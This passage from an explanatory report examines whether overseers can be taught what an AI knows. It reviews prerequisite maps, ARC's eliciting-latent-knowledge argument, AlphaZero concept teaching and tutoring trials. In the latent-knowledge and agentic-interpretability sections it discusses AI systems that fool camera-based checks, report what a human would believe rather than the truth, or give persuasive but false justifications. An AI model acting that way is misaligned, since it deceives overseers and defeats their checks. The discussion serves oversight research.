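Students' success depended on an item's position on the map. They answered about 70% of the extra questions correctly for the most advanced items within their state, about 27% for items just beyond it, and almost none for items many steps further on. If the map and the assessment were perfect and every student were equally prone to slips and guesses, all mastered items would have one success rate and all other items another. Uzun and Doble think the gradual decline may mean that slips and guesses depend on how much a student knows,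 but they accept that errors in the map could also contribute.

The mastery figures cover about 76 million attempts. Students mastered an item by answering enough practice questions correctly, with explanations available throughout. Between 1.5% and 4.1% of attempts, depending on the course, ended in outright failure; students more often left an item unfinished. Uzun and Doble attribute the higher success rate in college algebra to more motivated students, many of them adults. If so, motivation alone can shift the success rate by more than ten percentage points, so the rate is only a rough measure of the map's accuracy. Of the 500 most popular items in Algebra I, 14 had success rates below 60%, possibly because the map lacked a prerequisite or the explanations were poor. As with the elementary school figure, these success rates can't be compared with anything, because ALEKS offers students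 only items from their outer fringe.

Students also forgot some of what they had mastered. Weeks later, they correctly answered about 60% of questions on items at the edge of their knowledge and about 80% on items with several layers of later material above them. Uzun and Doble suggest that learning the later material reinforces the earlier items. Students who got further may also have learned the earlier items better to begin with.

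### Extracting links with language models

Language models can propose links for a whole curriculum far faster than a panel of teachers. For *EduGraph*, models proposed concepts and prerequisite links from China's national curriculum standards. A program then rejected any links that would form a loop, such as two concepts that each require the other. In an audit, two teachers confirmed 93.2% of the links as correct. But other models had filled in the verdicts beforehand, so the teachers may have let some doubtful ones through.

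The 93.2% is the map's precision, the share of proposed links that are right. *EduGraph* gives no figure for recall, the share of true links that the models found. Measuring recall properly would require checking pairs of concepts the models did not link, and 5,269 concepts make about 13.9 million pairs. The map has fewer than one link per concept, so it is probably missing many. For an overseer, a missing link may be worse than a false one, because it can leave them facing an explanation they can't follow, whereas a false link wastes time on an unnecessary lesson.

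*EduGraph* also compared the links with textbooks from 18 publishers and editions. Within the same stage of schooling, the books taught the prerequisite first in 78.3% of comparable cases, 28 percentage points more often than for random pairs. The remaining cases are not necessarily errors, since publishers often disagree about order.

Other results are less encouraging. In *From SQL Errors to Concept Gaps* (2026), experts rated 63.8% of the links in AI-built maps of two courses fully correct and 7.4% invalid, with the rest in between. They rated 60.9% of the concepts both valid and meaningful, whereas the language model GPT-4o-mini rated 90.7% fully valid. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a newer model might be stricter. Still, a mapmaker shouldn't rely on an AI's approval of a map without first comparing its ratings with those of experts.

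Filtering the links in a prerequisite map can remove contradictions without making the map more accurate. In *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (2026), an instructor used GPT-4 to map 26 lessons of a graduate course on AI, which produced 54 topics and 47 links. The procedure discarded every link that GPT-4 judged ambiguous or running in both directions. The remaining links can still be wrong, because a model can make the same error consistently. The filter also drops pairs of ideas that do explain each other, instead of merging them.

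*Capture-Calibrate-Coach* (2026) used a better standard. Three experts marked the correct links independently, so the comparison could reveal missing links as well as false ones. The paper concludes that language models can reliably build such maps from course materials, and that examples of correct links help them find prerequisites. But course materials already present ideas in a teachable order, and Steiner and Hochweber's models made many mistakes when given only task descriptions.

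### Reading links off formal proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Every proof must specify which earlier results it uses, and Lean rejects a proof if one is missing. A computer can therefore list a proof's dependencies without anyone's judgement. The list is complete by the proof checker's standard, but it usually contains far more detail than a human reader can use.

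Lean Blueprint, a system by the mathematician Patrick Massot, produces a more readable graph. It connects an ordinary mathematical text to the matching formal proofs and shows which proofs are finished. Authors declare the links in this graph by adding a "uses" command to the text, so the links do not come from Lean. *KnowTeX* (Uskuplu, Moss and de Paiva, 2026) presents a tool that draws such graphs from the same commands without any proof assistant. It draws a dashed line for a conceptual dependency when the command is in the statement of a theorem, because readers need the earlier idea to understand what the theorem means. It draws a solid line for a logical dependency when the command is in the proof.

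One example concerns rings, which are sets of objects that one can add and multiply. The first result is that if 1 equals 0 in a ring, then every element is zero. Readers need the definition of a ring to understand this statement, so a dashed line connects the definition and the result. The second result, that such a ring contains only one element, follows from the first, so a solid line connects the two results.

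Uskuplu and colleagues checked that KnowTeX produces the same graphs as earlier tools. This shows that the program reads the commands properly, but not that authors declare the right links. They also discuss Trouver, which uses machine learning to infer links from the text, and warn that it may miss links or add false ones. They did not test whether any of these graphs help people learn.

A logical dependency is not always a learning prerequisite. Cui and colleagues argue that the two should largely coincide in mathematics, since someone who gets 3 × 3 right but can't work out 3 + 3 has probably memorised the answer. That is plausible for arithmetic but often fails elsewhere. For example, the usual proof that common methods for calculating confidence intervals work in large samples relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements roughly follow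 a bell curve. Proving this theorem takes university mathematics, but the official can understand what an interval of 61% to 91% means without knowing the theorem or its proof. A different proof that the methods work might not use the theorem at all, so even a perfect list of dependencies describes one proof rather than what people need to know.

Some learning prerequisites are not logical dependencies. Under the formal definition of a limit, for every margin of error there is some distance within which the function stays inside that margin. Students can't follow this unless they are used to sentences in which "there is" comes after "for every" and the second quantity depends on the first. A graph of definitions and theorems doesn't include this reading skill. Lacking it may help explain why Osano's students could recite the definition but not use it.

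### Steps that experts no longer notice

Experts have practised some steps so often that they no longer notice taking them. In *RPKT*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2025) say this leads instructors to skip basic ideas that novices need. They call this the expert blind spot, citing Nathan, Koedinger and colleagues (2001). A statistician who maps the screening problem might include conditional probability and confidence intervals but overlook the habit of asking what each percentage is a percentage of.

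More questions from the QUERY procedure won't fix this, because they cover only the items already on the list. Language models may miss the same things, since experts wrote most of the textbooks and lessons the models draw on. Formal proofs expose skipped logical steps, but not missing reading skills or habits.

The best way to correct a map is to use learners' answers. If many people have mastered all the listed prerequisites for an item and still can't learn it, the map may be missing a prerequisite. The 14 Algebra I items with low success rates would be a good place to look. A mapmaker without learner data can watch a few novices work through the material and note where they get stuck.

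### Mapping a new AI output

The screening recommendation relies on textbook statistics, so a mapmaker could reuse existing courses and records. An overseer may also have to judge something that nobody has taught before, such as a new algorithm, and may have only a few hours. The AI that produced the output might also be the only practical source of a map. (If the output relies on ideas that no human has, it may be impossible for people to learn them at all, which is a separate problem.)

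| Condition | Questioning experts | Learners' answers | Language models | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past learners | works | fails for new items | works | works |
| No settled curriculum | works if experts understand the output | works | less reliable | works |
| Little time | small maps only | fails | works | works if a formal proof exists |
| Same AI draws the map | works if experts choose the items | works | unreliable | links reliable, relevance uncertain |

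Cui and colleagues found that AI models' mistakes don't follow human prerequisites, so models can't simply answer the questions in place of past learners. The best of their eight models answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, but it got all the mapped prerequisites right for only 48.2% of its correct answers, compared with 72.7% for the students. Better models wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that answers everything correctly can't show which failures lead to others. Prompting a model to imitate a novice might work better, but someone would have to check the imitation against real novices.

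The lack of a curriculum matters most for language models, because they can no longer copy the order of a course. Tang and colleagues built a system that works without a curriculum. A learner asks a question, and GPT-4o names a few concepts that the answer depends on. The learner marks each as known or unknown, and GPT-4o then names two to four prerequisites for each unknown concept. These steps repeat down to the basics. In a demonstration, the system traced the question of how backpropagation works in neural networks to gradient descent, then derivatives, then limits.

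The demonstration included no test of accuracy or learning. The map listed "loss functions" and "cost function" as separate concepts, though many textbooks treat them as the same. The system also relies on learners to judge what they already know, so a short question on each concept would be safer than a button marked "known".

When time is short, an expert can map only a few items. For 20 items there are 380 questions about a single failure, which would take about an hour and a half at 15 seconds each, though the expert could skip those that follow from earlier answers. Reviewing only the links an AI proposes would be much quicker, but it wouldn't reveal links the AI missed. If the output comes with a proof in Lean, a computer can list the proof's dependencies almost at once, but most outputs that officials have to judge, including the screening recommendation, are not theorems.

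If the AI under review also draws the map, its mistakes may affect both the map and its explanations. Using models from several developers might help, provided they don't make the same errors. The panels of models that labelled *EduGraph*'s test data agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.48 and 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An expert with little time could start by checking the links on which the models disagree.

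Comparing links will not reveal an item that every model leaves out. Suppose the AI that recommended the screening test draws a map for the official. The map might link all four statistical ideas correctly but omit why earlier diagnosis makes survival look longer even when nobody lives longer. Teachers who audited the links would find no errors, and the official could master every item and still accept the AI's argument based on five-year survival. To prevent this, someone other than the AI should help choose the items. For example, an epidemiologist could read the recommendation and list ways the recommendation might be wrong before seeing the map.

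## Whether people can be taught what only the AI knows

An epidemiologist can add a missing item to the official's map only if epidemiologists already know about it. An AI system might also rely on something no person knows. Ordering its explanations well would then help only if people could learn that knowledge from the AI.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that people may not be able to learn what only the AI knows, at least with reasonable resources. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

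To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the swap. This is latent knowledge, which an AI uses to make predictions but doesn't report. Christiano and colleagues want to train the AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but people can mark only the answers they can check. An AI that reports what it knows will get full marks, and so will one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. Teaching people more would make them harder to fool, so they could mark down more false answers.

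### Why teaching might cost more than training

Christiano and colleagues generously assume that the AI assistants doing the teaching are honest and do their best to help people understand the world. They still think the teaching could fail because of how the vault AI got its knowledge.

The vault AI learned by gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's numerical settings to reduce its errors. These adjustments don't have to make sense to anyone, whereas people learn by reading, arguing and experimenting, in steps they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to yield the same knowledge for the same effort. An assistant that could teach people everything the vault AI knows might therefore take far more computation to train than the vault AI did. If developers can't supply that much computation, people won't learn some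 of what the vault AI knows. The missing knowledge might include a fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The model that explains could easily cost much more to train. But this is only an argument that the problem is plausible. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone might refute the argument by showing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can.

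### Searching for the lesson itself

If gradient descent is good at finding knowledge, developers could use it to find something to teach people. Christiano and colleagues next consider a speculative proposal for doing this, called imitative generalization. A computer searches through possible changes to people's understanding of the world. For each change, a model predicts what forecasts people would make if they adopted it and had help from AI assistants. The search selects the change that leads to the best forecasts, after applying a penalty to changes that people find improbable.

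Suppose an AI can tell from a scan which small tumours will become dangerous, but no radiologist can. The search would try many sets of notes to find the one that best helps radiologists predict what happened to past patients. A set might include the note that scans from a certain hospital indicate danger. This could fit the records because the hospital treats the sickest patients. But radiologists would find it implausible as a rule about tumours, so it would count against the set. Radiologists would then use the best set to judge new scans.

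The objection is that the winning notes might not mention tumours at all. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or model uses to describe the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when an AI's categories don't correspond to people's in any simple way. Radiologists who followed the notes might make excellent forecasts and still be unable to say whether a patient has a tumour. The notes could also keep the word "tumour" but change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

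Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, in which an AI predicts well using patterns that people have no words for, than about tidy ones, such as people describing the world in terms of solid objects while an AI uses atoms. They don't expect a tidy mismatch, and they suspect that ordinary science could handle one fairly well.

Christiano and colleagues also don't think a mismatch would leave people stuck. Once the search has found a good model, people can study it directly instead of discovering everything in it for themselves. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules unaided, but if they could watch the code run, they might match its parts to familiar things in a few years. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because they can't yet describe how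 people would know they had found the right match.

### How much depends on the assumptions

ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if anyone can describe one coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. It does this because methods that work on AI systems about as capable as people could stop working soon afterwards, with little time to find new ones. This is a sensible standard for a safety method, but it doesn't measure how often overseers will face knowledge they can't learn. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

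ARC's report also requires a solution to be competitive, meaning that training an AI with it takes only a little more computation than training the same AI without it. Otherwise developers would be tempted to skip it. Suppose it costs $100 million to train an AI and $1 billion to train an assistant that can teach people what the AI knows. Teaching would fail by ARC's standard, but a government might still think the money well spent if the AI were going to run its power grid. Without the competitiveness requirement, the argument shows that teaching could be very expensive, but not that it is impossible.

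However, removing the requirement would help an overseer less than it seems to, because learning takes the overseer's time as well as computation. If the AI's reasons take five years to teach, an assistant that uses little computation won't help an overseer who must decide by Friday.

Without the worst-case assumption, researchers can measure how large the mismatch is. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. The mismatch is therefore far from total, at least for this system.

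*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its play. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form that the researchers' tests couldn't detect.

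Unfamiliar concepts are not necessarily better, either. Lomasov and colleagues note that this network is rated about 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Some of what it uses in place of human concepts may be familiarity with standard positions, which would not much help a student who wanted to understand chess more generally.

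### Teaching at the edge of a person's ability

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, and it usually involves looking inside a network. In agentic interpretability, a language model instead helps people understand it through conversation. The model keeps track of what the user knows and where they are confused, and it offers explanations without waiting for the right question. The user gradually builds up a picture of how the model works.

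The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of tasks a person can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. It resembles the outer fringe of a knowledge state, which depends on the prerequisites a person has mastered, but the zone also depends on the help available. A good tutor may therefore be able to widen the zone before the student learns anything new.

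In one of the paper's imagined examples, a chess model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a superhuman concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", designs puzzles around it and answers the player's questions. The invented name matters because of ontology mismatch, meaning that the model's concepts don't line up with human ones. Hewitt and other researchers have taught language models new words for concepts that differ slightly from ours, such as "machine good" for what a model counts as a good answer. A new word makes it clear that the meaning is unfamiliar, which the word "good" would hide.

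Kim and colleagues concede that their approach, agentic interpretability, relies on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool if a model deceives people successfully. In 2025 they thought that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to use this period to catch up. They also accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour, and they suggest that examining a network directly may suit high-stakes, safety-critical uses better. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because a wrong approval does the most harm in those uses. A model that tracks what its user doesn't know also has much of the information it would need to mislead that user.

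Researchers might guard against deception by questioning a model while they alter parts of its network. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with the changes researchers could see inside it. Kim and colleagues compare this to surgeons talking to a patient who is awake during brain surgery, but they offer it as an untested idea for future research.

They also warn that their approach will be hard to evaluate. Each user's replies shape the lesson, so two people rarely get the same one, and researchers can't easily tell which part of it helped. Language models could stand in for some of the users, but a person might not learn what a language model learns from the same conversation.

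The disagreement with ARC is smaller than it looks. Both sides assume honest assistants when they discuss teaching. ARC doubts that people could learn everything an AI knows, while Kim and colleagues hope that people can learn some of it, so both could be right.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most direct test of the hopeful view is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed absent from human play, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

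When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many continuations and picks the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that distinguish the best continuation from worse ones. At each step, the activity in a layer of the network is a long list of numbers, z, and a concept is another list, v, of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers looked for a v that gave the best continuation a higher score than the worse ones at every step, or a lower score for plans that work by preventing something. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most entries to zero and keep the concept simple.

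The researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger one to take about 61% of the points in a match. These positions should involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

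To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in the network's activity, once using AlphaZero's games and once using grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match regardless of how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

People may still be able to learn the other 98%, since some were well-known ideas and the teachability test used a neural network. What is hard for a network to learn may differ from what is hard for a person. In the test, brief training on a small set of examples brought the student to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training to reach. Teaching a concept can therefore take much less training than discovering it, at least between two versions of the same network.

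The grandmasters' test had three phases. Each player first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned at random to the first or last phase. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and each player had different concepts.

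| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(For the fourth player the paper gives a gain of 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.) Together the players went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

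In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, provoked a pawn move by the opponent, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which makes up for the time the detour seems to waste. Several moves later, this weakness allows AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and two of four after it.

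#### What the scores can show

With only four players, no single score means much. If the puzzles in both phases were equally hard and the second player learned nothing, a gain of three or more would still occur about one time in five. The combined gain is harder to attribute to chance, because under the same assumptions, and treating every puzzle as independent, a gain that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

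But Schut and colleagues point out that the players may have improved because the lessons prompted them to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, not because they learned the concepts. They think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves, but they can't rule it out. A control group could have separated the two explanations. Half of the players would have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, as some of the student networks did, and then tried the same final puzzles. Without a control group, the study is what the researchers call a proof of concept. It shows that AlphaZero's examples can plausibly teach the best players in the world something, but not how much of the gain came from any particular concept.

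The lessons also contained no explanation in words. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, but they admit it isn't obvious exactly what its puzzles have in common. The grandmasters could learn from examples because they already knew so much chess. Schut and colleagues think other learners might need a different kind of teaching. The official would probably need much more than a few solved cases.

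The scoring also poses a problem for oversight, because a move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is stronger than any person, but it means the players learned to agree with the AI. Overseers also have to notice when the AI is wrong. A better test for them would include some positions where AlphaZero chose badly and measure how often the players rejected its move.

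### Ten years of Go

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals now train with neural networks daily. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that human play improved as players broke away from traditional strategies.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "tension", meaning how much the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. When tension is high, one move can affect several fights at once. To measure it, they used a Go program to estimate who would control each point, added stones at random, and recorded which areas' estimates changed together.

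Professionals after 2016 played with more tension than those before, at a level close to that of Leela Zero, a strong neural network program. They also played slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than earlier professionals did, whereas the mixed group of tournament programs in the study did the opposite. This suggests that players learned something about how to coordinate the whole board, rather than simply copying where programs tend to put their stones.

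Tension was fairly stable until 2007 and began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so AlphaGo can't have caused the early rise. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with Crazy Stone and other programs of that period, which searched by playing out many random games. Those programs may have influenced professionals, but so may other changes in how people trained and competed. Tension then peaked between 2016 and 2019 and settled at a high level. Everyone could use the new programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of professionals who went without them.

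Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games because beginners leave many fights unresolved, so more tension doesn't necessarily mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues had to use other features, such as how often players captured stones, to tell modern professionals from beginners. They also found that people made more errors as fights accumulated towards the end of the middle game, while the tournament programs' error rates stayed low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs do.

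Cerioli and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, which found that players made better and more original moves after AI arrived, but used a narrower range of patterns. This could be a problem for oversight if it means people are adopting an AI's habits without knowing when they apply. Go players can at least test a habit by trying a different move and seeing how the program replies. Schut and colleagues suggest giving chess players the same opportunity, since the grandmasters in their study saw only fixed continuations and had limited time to study them.

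Explanations in words may now help too. *AI Finds A Way* cites Ma and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models can justify their moves in English. ARC's argument is a reason for caution, because a model could learn to give the justification a person would find convincing instead of the one that led to the move. Players could test a justification by using it to predict the model's moves in new positions.

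### Teaching some concepts and covering them all

Schut and colleagues could choose which concepts to teach. They discarded nearly all of the concepts they found, which didn't weaken the study because its purpose was to show that people could learn some of them. An overseer can't choose, and being able to learn other concepts doesn't help if the AI's recommendation depends on one they can't learn.

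The grandmasters improved on eight of 13 concepts, all of which had already passed the filters. If an output relied on three concepts like these, and an overseer had an 8 in 13 chance of improving on each, independently of the others, the overseer would improve on all three only about 23% of the time. Improving on a concept also doesn't mean mastering it, since the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after their lessons.

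An overseer also needs to know when their understanding is incomplete. A chess player benefits from learning five new ideas from AlphaZero even if there are many more to learn, but an official who learns five of the six ideas behind a recommendation may feel ready to approve it, even though the error may be in the sixth.

One response is to accept only outputs whose reasons people can learn. The health authority could ask for the best screening policy that its statisticians can understand, even if the AI has a better one. Christiano and colleagues mention avoiding AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans, but they fear that someone will use such systems anyway if they work well enough.

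Overseers may not always need to understand everything. In ARC's example, people don't have to know how a thief could fool the camera, as long as they get an honest answer about whether the diamond is still there. A randomized trial could show whether a screening test saves lives even if nobody could follow the AI's reasoning for recommending it, but the authority might have to wait ten years for the result.

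## Trials of tutoring systems that choose what comes next

If people can learn at least some of what an AI knows, someone has to decide what to teach them first and when to move on. Tutoring programs have made these decisions for decades. Trials show that many of these programs help students learn, but few trials can show whether the order of the material made any difference.

### How a program decides when to move on

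Many programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, the standard form of knowledge tracing. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, explain how it works in Cognitive Tutor, a family of programs from Carnegie Mellon University that teach mathematics and programming. Each skill has four parameters, which the developers estimate from the records of earlier students:

- p(L₀), the chance that a student knows the skill before starting to practise it
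- p(T), the chance of learning the skill each time there is an opportunity to use it
- p(G), the chance of guessing correctly without knowing the skill
- p(S), the chance of slipping up despite knowing it

Suppose the official is practising conditional probability, and the four values are 30%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The official gets the first problem right.

- The chance of knowing the skill and not slipping up is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
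- The chance of not knowing the skill and guessing correctly is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
- The chance that the official already knew the skill is therefore 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66.
- The official may also have learned the skill from this problem, which raises the estimate to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.2, or about 0.73.

The first three steps are the same calculation the examiner used to find the official's knowledge state. The fourth allows for learning during practice. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate from 30% to 24%. Three right answers in a row raise it to 99%, above the 95% at which Cognitive Tutor counts a skill as mastered.

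Cognitive Tutor picks problems that exercise a student's weaker skills and moves the student to the next section once every skill in the current one has passed 95%. Knowledge tracing therefore controls how long a student stays on a section, but the people who wrote the course decide the order of the sections. ALEKS instead uses its prerequisite map to decide which topics a student may start.

Corbett and colleagues describe a study in which 25 students practised programming until they had mastered every skill, while another 21 did only the 38 required problems. On the tests, 56% of the first group scored at least 90%, compared with 24% of the second. But students in the first group also solved an average of 29 extra problems, so the result is at least as much evidence for more practice as for choosing problems well.

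The program also overestimated how well students who reached mastery would do on the tests, predicting an average of about 90% when they averaged 83%. After two follow-up studies, the researchers concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the program, such as choosing whichever operation the on-screen skill meter had not yet ticked off. The weaker students' factual knowledge of the subject was, the more the program tended to overestimate them (a correlation of −0.63). An overseer who lacks a prerequisite might similarly get through practice questions by noticing what they have in common.

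High schools had too little time for full mastery learning, so the developers capped the number of problems in each section. At their main research site in Pittsburgh, on average only 18% of students mastered every skill in a section. The rest moved on when they reached the cap.

### Trials of whole tutoring systems

VanLehn (2012) summarises a review from the previous year that compared three kinds of tutoring program with no tutoring. Programs that respond only to a student's final answer raised test scores by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (165 comparisons). Programs that give hints and feedback on each step of a solution raised them by 0.76 (28 comparisons). Programs that break the steps down further raised them by only 0.40 (26 comparisons).

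Even the simplest of these programs can choose the next problem, so sequencing is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.31 and 0.76. Help during the problem is a more plausible explanation. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different students and subjects. More detailed help also isn't always better, as the 0.40 shows.

In *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Kulik and Fletcher (2016) combined 50 evaluations of programs that help students while they work on a problem. The median effect was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. But the effect depended heavily on the test. It averaged 0.73 in the 38 evaluations that used locally written tests, usually designed to match the lessons, and 0.13 in the nine that used standardized tests. Effects were also smaller in larger studies, averaging 0.78 in those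 with up to 80 participants and 0.30 in those with more than 250.

The results for school mathematics are even weaker. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, covered 34 groups of students and found at most a small benefit, which Kulik and Fletcher put at about 0.05 standard deviations.

#### Cognitive Tutor in 147 schools

John Pane and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a much larger trial of Cognitive Tutor's first algebra course. It included 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, with about 25,500 students (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018, *Mastery Learning in Practice*). The researchers matched similar schools, then randomly assigned them to adopt the course or keep their existing one. Each school took part for two years, with new students in the second.

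*Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the US education department's research institute (IES), reports no significant difference in the first year. In the second year, students in high schools with the course scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in the other high schools. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. The high school results cover 5,328 students in the first year and 5,738 in the second, according to the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016).

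The schools received new textbooks and four days of teacher training along with the software. The education news site K-12 Dive reported that RAND could not tell whether the software or the whole programme had raised the scores.

The course raised scores in the second year but not in the first, and the software's logs make it harder still to credit the sequence for that gain. Israni and colleagues examined logs from 18 of the high schools. In the first year, students mostly took the units in the standard order. In the second, many schools asked for a different order to suit state standards and exams. Students also left sections without mastering them more often, and the typical student spent 24 hours on the software instead of 33.

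This doesn't prove that order is unimportant. By the second year, teachers had more experience with the course, and the new order may have fitted their lessons better. Israni and colleagues also found that students tended to score lower on the final test if a teacher moved them on from a section before they had mastered it. This may be because teachers moved students who were already struggling, though the researchers found that such hidden differences would have to be fairly large to explain the result. Even if the effect is real, it concerns when to leave a topic rather than which topic should come first.

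#### Why ALEKS matches ordinary teaching

ALEKS should be a better test of sequencing, since its map controls the choice of topics. In *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of ALEKS on learning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies containing 24 groups of students and found that ALEKS was as good as traditional classroom teaching but no better. In *The Effects of ALEKS on Mathematics Learning in K-12 and Higher Education*, Sun, Else-Quest and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion from 56 effect sizes and 9,238 students, with an average effect of 0.05. When teachers used ALEKS in addition to ordinary teaching, the average effect was 0.43, with a wide 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.83.

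One likely reason for the tie is that ordinary courses are already in a sensible order. Teachers and textbook writers rarely put quadratic equations before linear ones. A prerequisite map can therefore improve a course mainly by adapting it to each student, for example by letting one skip fractions and having another review them. This helps most when students in a class differ widely in what they know.

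When ALEKS replaces a teacher, students also lose someone who can notice confusion, answer an unexpected question or make a bored student keep going. This may explain why ALEKS did better as a supplement, but students who used it that way may also have practiced for more hours. Fang and colleagues found larger effects when students used ALEKS for shorter periods, which might mean that its novelty wears off. These results don't show that the map is wrong, because a program could choose every topic perfectly and still only match a teacher who explains things better.

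### Trials that change only the choice of activity

To isolate the effect of sequencing, researchers must give both groups the same program and change only how it chooses the next activity. Many of these trials use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from past results which actions lead to the highest reward. Here the action is choosing the next activity, and the reward is usually how much the student learns.

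*Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) summarises the main review of this work, by Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2019). In 21 studies, at least one learned sequence did significantly better than every sequence the researchers compared it with. The review gives the total number of studies as 36 in one place and 41 in another, so the success rate was either 58% or 51%. Only one study found that a comparison sequence did significantly better.

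The success rate varied greatly with what the algorithm was choosing. It was highest for flashcards, such as foreign words and their translations, where learned sequences did better in 11 of 14 studies. Each word can be learned without the others, so the main decision is when to repeat it. Psychologists have studied this timing for over a century and have good models of how people forget.

Other studies kept the topics in a fixed order and let the algorithm choose the type of activity, such as a worked solution or a problem to solve. Learned sequences led to better results in four of ten such studies, and in another four they helped only the weaker students. This fits earlier evidence that novices learn more from worked solutions and experts learn more from solving problems.

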